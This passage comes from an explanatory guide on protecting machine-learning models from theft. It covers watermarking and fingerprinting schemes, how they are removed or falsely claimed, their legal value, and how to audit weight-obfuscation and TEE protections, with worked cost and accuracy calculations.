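The app store usually doesn't have the developer's training data. THEMIS can instead use public AI-generated pictures that the model labels, but the result is less accurate. The table shows the ranges for three networks and four collections of pictures.

| Training pictures available | Marked pictures that got the secret label | Accuracy lost |
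|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6–98.8% | 0.1–0.9 points |
| One tenth | 86.6–95.0% | 1.9–6.7 points |
| None | 80.1–89.6% | 3.5–12.8 points |

Huang and colleagues count a suspect model as a copy if it gives the secret label to at least 40% of the marked pictures. They chose this threshold after comparing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models.

THEMIS succeeded on 81.14% of the real apps. It failed on apps protected against repackaging and on models it could not decrypt. An app counted as a success if it kept running and gave the secret answer, but the researchers didn't report how accurate the apps remained. One of the apps checks for skin cancer, and THEMIS had no labelled pictures for it. An app store should ask the developer before risking a loss of several points of accuracy in such an app.

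The researchers also left out attacks by fine-tuning and pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) because app models are read-only. But THEMIS shows how to remove the read-only restriction, and its code is public.

### What CREDIT's certificate covers

*CREDIT*, by Shen and colleagues, is meant to detect surrogates that a thief has trained on a model's answers. The owner adds random noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each input before its answer. To test a suspect model, the owner gives both models the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. If the estimate is above a threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a copy.

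In the tests, the scores perfectly separated surrogates from unrelated models for all four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Unrelated models scored about 0.05 in one test, and a surrogate scored 2.29 in another. When an attacker accepted lower accuracy to make the surrogate look less similar, its score fell only to 2.20. The noise lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

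The certificate is a mathematical limit on how often the test gives a wrong verdict. For each of the two possible errors, accusing an unrelated model and missing a copy, it has the form

probability of error ≤ exp(−2nt² ÷ C²), with C = 2(2k + 1) ln n.

Here n is the number of test inputs, t is the distance between the threshold and the model's expected score, and k is a setting of the estimate. With the researchers' 1,000 inputs, k = 3 and a threshold halfway between 0.05 and 2.29, t is 1.12 and C is about 96.7. This gives

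exp(−2 × 1,000 × 1.12² ÷ 96.7²) ≈ 0.76.

The certificate would therefore allow each error to happen up to 76% of the time. Reducing the limit to 1% would take about 40,000 inputs, four times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The clear separation in the experiments is much better evidence than the certificate.

The proof also assumes that copies have expected scores above the threshold and that independent models have expected scores below it. A larger test would not remove this assumption. The proof limits only the error from estimating those scores on a finite number of inputs. In a dispute, the accused company could argue that it didn't copy the model, and that its own model scores high because it used the same public base model or similar data. Shen and colleagues define independent models as trained from scratch on unrelated data, so their certificate doesn't rule out that explanation.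 The test also requires the suspect model's embeddings, which a service that returns only labels doesn't provide.

### How thieves remove or hide a mark

Weight watermarks survive ordinary changes quite well. In tests by Uchida and colleagues, all 256 bits survived fine-tuning, even on a different task. They also survived when 65% of the layer's weights were pruned, and at 80% only two bits were wrong. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) also describes the scheme as robust against pruning. A thief is more likely to remove the mark by attacking it deliberately. Liu and colleagues cite later work that removed such marks by shifting the weights or retraining the model. Renumbering the units in the previous layer would also scramble the message without changing the model's answers, although the owner could undo this by matching the copy's units with the original's.

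A thief can also write a second message over the first. This made 30.9% of the first message's bits wrong in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4% in the largest. Even in the smallest layer, 177 of 256 bits stayed correct, and an unrelated model would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching that many. The larger problem is that the copy now also contains the thief's mark, so both parties can claim it. The owner can settle the dispute with a dated record of their mark.

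Distillation is a greater threat to secret question-and-answer pairs, because the thief's queries are unlikely to include the secret pictures and so the surrogate usually doesn't learn the secret answers. A method called EWE ties the secret pairs to features the model needs for its normal work, so a surrogate is more likely to learn both. Another method, DAWN, gives wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries and keeps a record of them. A surrogate trained on these answers learns the errors, but honest customers receive them too.

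Shen and colleagues compared how well such methods recognise surrogates, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The scheme with random labels scored 52 to 80%, and EWE, despite its design, scored only 49 to 63%. By contrast, the THEMIS researchers report that distilled copies gave the secret answer to 83 to 94% of marked pictures. The experiments used different marks and attacks, so an owner can't assume either result applies to its own model.

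A thief who offers a stolen language model as a service can block prompts that look unnatural. *Construction-Driven Injection* therefore uses secret prompts whose statistics are close to those of ordinary text. If a prompt is too ordinary, however, a customer may trigger the secret reply by accident.

### False claims and registered secrets

A dishonest company could use the same methods to claim somebody else's model. This takes almost no work with a weight watermark. If a row of the key gives the wrong bit, the accuser reverses every sign in that row. In the earlier example, (1, 2, −1) becomes (−1, −2, 1), the sum changes from −0.4 to 0.4, and the bit changes from 0 to 1. About 128 reversals are enough to make a random key produce any 256-bit message from any model. Passport layers don't reliably prevent such claims either, because researchers later found substitute passports that worked.

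The standard defence against false accusations of theft is to register the secret key in advance. The owner calculates a short checksum of the model, the key and the owner's name, and has a trusted service date it. The checksum reveals nothing about the key, but nobody can change the key later without changing the checksum. An accuser who invents a key after seeing another company's model can only register it with a later date. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model registered this way, though registration would cost an owner very little.

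They also found that registration alone isn't enough. An accuser can alter pictures so that nearly every model built for the same task misclassifies them, register them with those wrong labels, and wait for a competitor to release a model. In a test on CIFAR-10, an independently trained model with a different architecture and training data matched 94.3% of the accuser's labels, far above even a strict 48% threshold for identifying copies. The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, where 68.4% of the labels matched. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting the training of the accuser's models. The probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁴ doesn't apply here, because the accuser didn't draw the labels at random.

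Fingerprints are also vulnerable to false claims of ownership. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows such claims succeeding against several fingerprinting methods and proposes a fingerprint that must produce a specific signature chosen beforehand.

A judge or neutral expert can defend against prepared claims by choosing the secret inputs and labels for the owner, which for a watermark has to happen before the model's release. The expert can also train several independent models for the same task and test the accuser's secret on them. If they match too, the claim fails. For weight marks, the expert should also test the public base model, because an accuser could register a key that finds the message in that model and in every model fine-tuned from it. The accused company can make its own model harder to fool through special training. In one test, this reduced the matches from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered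 accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

The attack requires data similar to the accused company's, so false claims are less likely against a model trained on rare or private data, such as one company's photographs of faulty machine parts.

### What a mark is worth in a dispute

Even a perfect match proves only that one model came from another, which may not be enough to win in court. In Feist v. Rural, a US case about telephone directories, Rural had put invented entries into its directory to catch copiers, and four of those entries turned up in Feist's. The copying was beyond doubt, but in 1991 the Supreme Court ruled for Feist because copyright didn't protect the plain list of names and numbers.

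The owner of a model needs a legal right as well as a mark. It may be unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a computer rather than a person sets their values. Trade secret law may also apply, but the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully. An owner who ships a marked but unencrypted model in an app could have trouble on both points. Encrypting the file helps show that the owner tried to keep the model secret, and a contract can forbid customers to extract it.

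The owner also has to convince the court that the mark is reliable evidence. US federal judges may consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. If the owner registered random labels before the theft, the error rate is simple to calculate and an opposing expert can check it. If the owner reveals all its secret pairs in the first dispute, other thieves can train their copies to answer them differently, so it is safer to register several separate sets and reveal one at a time.

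A suspect may refuse to let anyone inspect the model. If the suspect sells access to it, the owner can send the secret questions as an ordinary customer. If the model gives the expected answers, this evidence may persuade a court to order the suspect to hand over the weights, which the owner could then check for a weight watermark too. If the suspect uses the copy only internally, the owner may never find out that it exists.

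The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts can estimate what a mark is worth. Its expected loss from theft was $180,000 over three years. If it discovered a quarter of thefts and recovered half of its loss in those cases, the mark would save

0.25 × 0.5 × $180,000 = $22,500.

Two weeks of an engineer's time would cost about $7,500, so marking the model would be worthwhile unless legal fees used up the difference between that cost and the amount the company expected to recover. The mark wouldn't help the company recover any money from a thief in a country where it can't enforce a judgment.

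Watermarks don't prevent theft, because a marked copy works just as well for the thief as an unmarked one. The watermark in Mistral's leaked model, for example, didn't stop anyone from downloading or running it. Watermarks are most useful where other protections don't help, such as when a paying customer leaks an unlocked model. If every customer's copy contains a different watermark, the owner can find out whose copy leaked.

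## Testing a protection before relying on it

ModelObfuscator, DarkneTZ and ArrowCloak did well in their designers' tests, but later attacks defeated all three. An owner should therefore test a protection on its own model, or at least know which tests to demand from a vendor. No standard procedure exists for such tests. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works on attacks and defences for AI on devices, call for standards to measure both security and performance. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out that even researchers who steal models measure their success in different ways, and recommends stating what each attacker could see and do before comparing attacks.

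### Describing the thief

A test starts with a written description of what the thief sees, knows and can spend. Zhou and colleagues give a good example in their work on weight obfuscation. The table compares it with a description that would suit the company selling a model that spots faults in machine parts, if the company fears theft by a customer with its own server.

| | Thief in the test by Zhou and colleagues | Customer of the machine-parts company |
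|---|---|---|
| Sees | Everything the GPU receives and computes, and the model's answers | The same, for months |
| Knows | The architecture, the public base model and how the disguise works | The same |
| Can spend | Labelled examples, up to 1% of the owner's training set | 5,000 labelled photographs a day and an engineering team |
| Lacks | The private weights, the training data, the secret numbers and everything inside the TEE | The same, unless it attacks the TEE itself |

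The thief in both columns knows how the disguise works. Designers publish their methods and employees change jobs, so the disguise should protect the model as long as the secret numbers stay secret.

A test with a few hundred labelled examples is weak evidence of how a protection will perform against a customer who collects 5,000 a day. Zhou and colleagues assume that the thief runs the software as intended and only records what happens. A customer who controls the GPU could return false results to see how the trusted execution environment (TEE) reacts, so the company would need a separate test for that. The company should also list the attacks it has decided to leave out, such as those on the TEE's hardware, because somebody else has to judge those risks.

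### Measures and baselines

The tester needs both the black-box baseline and a white-box baseline, which is the accuracy of a thief who has all the weights. Both thieves need the same public base model, the same labelled examples and equally careful training. A weak black-box baseline will make the protection look worse than it is, and a weak attack on the protected model will make the protection look better than it is.

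Several measures describe the surrogate model that the thief ends up with:

- Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs that it answers correctly.
- Agreement, which researchers also call fidelity, is the share of inputs for which it gives the same answer as the protected model, including the wrong answers.
- The ratio to the baseline is its accuracy divided by the black-box baseline.
- The share of the gap closed shows how far the exposed weights took the thief from one baseline to the other:

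share closed = (surrogate accuracy − black-box baseline) ÷ (white-box baseline − black-box baseline).

Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on only 80% of inputs, because they can make different mistakes. A stolen copy may therefore be accurate enough for a rival who wants a working product, but agree with the original too rarely for a fraudster who wants to test claims on a copy of an insurer's model.

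The tester should also set a threshold for success before running any attack. Zhou and colleagues count a theft as successful if the surrogate's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the original's. This threshold works for a thief who wants to sell a rival product, but it can miss other damage. Zhang and colleagues tested DarkneTZ on AlexNet, a small image classifier that was 56.60% accurate on CIFAR-100. The surrogate built with the exposed weights was only 41.57% accurate and agreed with the original on 52.47% of pictures, so the theft failed by the five-point threshold. But when the researchers used this surrogate to create slightly altered pictures, 95.15% of them fooled the original, compared with 24.89% for a surrogate built without the exposed weights.

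*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds a measure of efficiency, which relates the surrogate's accuracy to the number of queries. Measuring it at several query budgets, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000, is useful because a protection that forces a thief to make ten times as many queries may stop some thieves but not others.

### A worked audit

Zhou and colleagues published all the figures needed to audit ArrowCloak on one model, a BERT base they had fine-tuned for MNLI. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table includes their own newer disguise, which mixes columns and rows.

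| What the thief used | Accuracy | Ratio to the baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 84.67% | 1.85 | 100% |
| ArrowCloak's weights, after the Collapse attack | 83.59% | 1.83 | 97% |
| No protected weights | 45.80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| The newer disguise's weights, after Collapse | 35.86% | 0.78 | −26% |
| ArrowCloak's weights, without undoing the disguise | 32.03% | 0.70 | −35% |

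The gap between the baselines is 84.67 − 45.80 = 38.87 points. The attack on ArrowCloak closed 83.59 − 45.80 = 37.79 of them, or 97%. The surrogate is 1.08 points below the white-box baseline, well within the five-point threshold. (Strictly, the threshold refers to the original's own accuracy. The white-box thief had trained the weights a little further, so the two may differ slightly.)

Chance cannot explain the result. The accuracies match 867, 856 and 469 correct answers out of 1,024, so the test probably used that many sentence pairs. The typical error from testing on so few is

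√(0.8467 × 0.1533 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points for the white-box baseline and 1.6 for the black-box one. A difference of 1.08 points between the surrogate and the white-box baseline may be accidental, but a difference of 37.79 is not.

The black-box baseline is harder to trust, since a more skilled thief might have done better with the same examples. If that thief had reached 65%, ArrowCloak's ratio would improve sharply, from 1.83 to 1.29, even though the attack would still have closed 95% of the gap (18.59 of 19.67 points). The share of the gap closed is therefore usually a better summary than the ratio.

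A share near zero would show that this attack, with this budget, gained nothing from the exposed weights. A better attack might still succeed, and the result might not apply to another model. The black-box baseline could also be high, in which case the model would be easy to imitate through its answers. A share far below zero, as in the last two rows, means only that the thief would have done better to ignore the weights.

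Negative values also distort averages by cancelling positive ones. Over nine combinations of model and task, the newer disguise held the surrogate to 1.00 times the baseline on average. But in five of the nine, the thief did better with the disguised weights than without them, by up to 37% of the gap. If the thief picks the better of the two surrogates each time, the disguised weights close about 10% of the gap on average, which is still far better protection than ArrowCloak provides.

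### Adapting the attack to the protection

The tester should begin with published attacks. Zhou and colleagues have released the code for Collapse, for example. A new protection will usually survive these, because its designers had them in mind, so the tester then has to write an attack against the protection itself. Four steps help:

1. List everything that the protection leaves unchanged, such as the column directions that survive scaling.
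2. List every secret that the protection uses more than once to save time, such as ArrowCloak's single mask direction or a small store of noise patterns.
3. Compare the exposed values with the public base model and with one another. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* recommends testing everything the accelerator sees together, since ArrowCloak's individual columns looked random and only the whole layer gave the mask away.
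4. Give the attack one of the secrets, such as the order of the columns. If the rest is then easy to work out, the protection depends on that secret alone.

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the protection or a programming error stopped it. The attack should reach the white-box baseline when the protection is switched off. Because the tester knows all the secrets, they can also check each stage of the attack separately. Zhou and colleagues checked the stages in three runs on BERT base. Collapse put every column in the right place, estimated the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity and found 99.22% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed.

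An adapted attack takes time to develop. For the machine-parts company, a month of an engineer's work costs $15,000, which is reasonable to spend on testing a protection worth up to $120,000. AI agents can do part of the work. Olejnik and Naskrecki have used them to find failures in published cryptographic constructions.

The tester should then repeat the attack with different models, datasets and random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a program, such as the starting values and the secret masks. If an attack succeeds with one seed in ten, a single run misses it 90% of the time. Ten runs still miss it 35% of the time, and 30 runs miss it 4% of the time:

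0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The attack's best run matters more than its average, because a thief can try many seeds and keep the best surrogate. An owner with only one model to protect can do most of these runs on that model and its own data. Testing one or two other models is enough to show whether a good result was luck.

### Measuring the cost on the real device

Counting operations helps to compare designs but predicts delay poorly. Zhang and colleagues confirmed on Intel's SGX that three older partitions became steadily slower as the TEE did more of the computation. Their own design, TEESlice, took about twice as long as predicted by a simple estimate from its operation count.

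Timings of a protection often leave out data transfer. In the prototype by Zhou and colleagues, one block of BERT base took 922.8 milliseconds with ArrowCloak, and 389.6 of those were spent moving data. For all 12 blocks, that comes to about 11 seconds with data transfer and 6.4 seconds without it.

The tester should time the whole path from the user's input to the finished answer, with the protection on and off, on the cheapest device the owner supports. Slow answers matter as well as typical ones, so it makes sense to report the time within which 95% of answers arrive. A test on a phone needs to run for about half an hour, because phones slow down when they get hot. For a server, the tester should raise the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops growing.

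Memory use needs to be measured at its peak, separately for the TEE and the rest of the device. An app that normally uses 2 GB but briefly needs 5 GB may crash on a phone with 4 GB.

Energy is power multiplied by time. Suppose a phone draws 4 watts for 0.5 seconds to produce an unprotected answer, and 3 watts for 2 seconds to produce a protected one:

4 × 0.5 = 2 joules and 3 × 2 = 6 joules.

The protected model draws less power but uses three times as much energy per answer. A battery that holds 54,000 joules would last for 27,000 unprotected answers or 9,000 protected ones, if the phone did nothing else.

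### Errors in papers and vendors' claims

Most owners will rely at least partly on somebody else's tests. The table lists six common errors, how to recognise them and what to ask for.

| Error | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker only used the disguised weights directly | The surrogate is less accurate than the black-box baseline, or "no better than guessing" | An attack that first tries to undo the disguise |
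| The attacker ignored the public base model | The thief starts from random weights, or the text never names the base model | The same test with the exact base model |
| One random seed | Results without a range or a number of runs | At least five runs, with the best one for the thief |
| Small, old networks | Only classifiers such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | A test on a model of the owner's type and size |
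| Security borrowed from a hard problem | "Based on LWE", without a proof that breaking the protection would solve LWE | The proof, and a specialist's opinion of it |
| Delay without data transfer | Operation counts, or times for a single layer | The time from input to answer on a named device |

The choice of public base model can determine whether an attack succeeds. For instance, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* failed on GPT-2 with an unrelated public model. A vendor who tested only that case could truthfully claim that the protection had worked.

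A single seed is a weakness even in good work, such as the tests of Collapse, where only the large differences mean anything.

Defence papers also tend to study older networks. Of the 44 that Tsiatsikas and colleagues mapped, only five dealt with large language models, and all five appeared in 2024 or 2025. Results for image classifiers do not necessarily hold for language models. For example, HPNN's sign flips ruined a small digit recogniser but barely affected language models.

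Claims about hard problems are the most difficult for an outsider to check, because they often come with real mathematics and statistics. ArrowCloak's designers supported their claim by testing whether the changes from fine-tuning followed a bell curve. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* repeated the test on other models. Only one of 48 layers in a vision transformer passed, and none of the 256 layers in two image generators did. The researchers then built a vision transformer whose changes did follow a bell curve, and their attack still put 99.91% of the columns in the right order. If a vendor says that a certain property makes a protection safe, an owner can likewise build a model with that property and attack it.

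### After the release

A protection that passes every test can still fail later. About a year after ArrowCloak was published, an attack removed its mask. An owner should repeat the audit whenever a relevant attack appears, and at least before each new version of the model.

Regularly changing the secrets that disguise a model's weights can help a thief, as the Collapse attack showed, although changing keys is good practice for encrypted files and the credentials that give access to them. Zhou and colleagues need four disguised versions of the weights to remove the low-rank mask. If the TEE changed its secrets after every five answers, a thief would have four versions after 16 answers. Changing the sparse mask as well would not solve the problem, since they describe how to adapt Collapse to that case, although they report no test of the adaptation. Before choosing how often to change the secrets,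 an owner should run the attack with as many versions as a device would produce in its lifetime.

Theft from a customer's own machine usually leaves no trace with the owner, so the signs are indirect:

- A key service gets requests from an unknown processor, or from the same licence in two places.
- A server that holds the weights sends out an amount of data close to the size of the model.
- A rival's product gives the secret answers of the owner's watermark.
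- A customer uses the licensed model much less while its business stays the same. A factory that still makes 5,000 parts a day but has only 500 checked may be running a copy for the rest.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as the factory having bought another product. The signs are still reasons to investigate, and the owner should save the relevant logs before asking questions.

When researchers break a protection, the owner should first run their attack on its own model, which may take only seconds for a model like BERT. If the attack works, the owner should treat every copy already shipped as exposed. An update can't undo this, since anyone who has already recorded the disguised weights can apply the new attack to the recording. The owner can still protect newer weights by not releasing them under the broken scheme. It can move the model to its own server or to protected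 hardware, and use watermarks and contracts for the copies that remain outside. These steps are easier if the app was built from the start to switch to a server or load a differently protected model.

Replacing the protection isn't always worth the money. Suppose the machine-parts company learns of an attack after two years, when a third of its model's original $1.2 million advantage is left. If the attack raises the yearly risk of theft from 10% to 30%, the expected loss over the last year rises from

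0.10 × 1 × ½ × $400,000 = $20,000 to 0.30 × 1 × ½ × $400,000 = $60,000.

The company should then spend at most $40,000 on a replacement, and less if the replacement would stop only some of the additional thefts.
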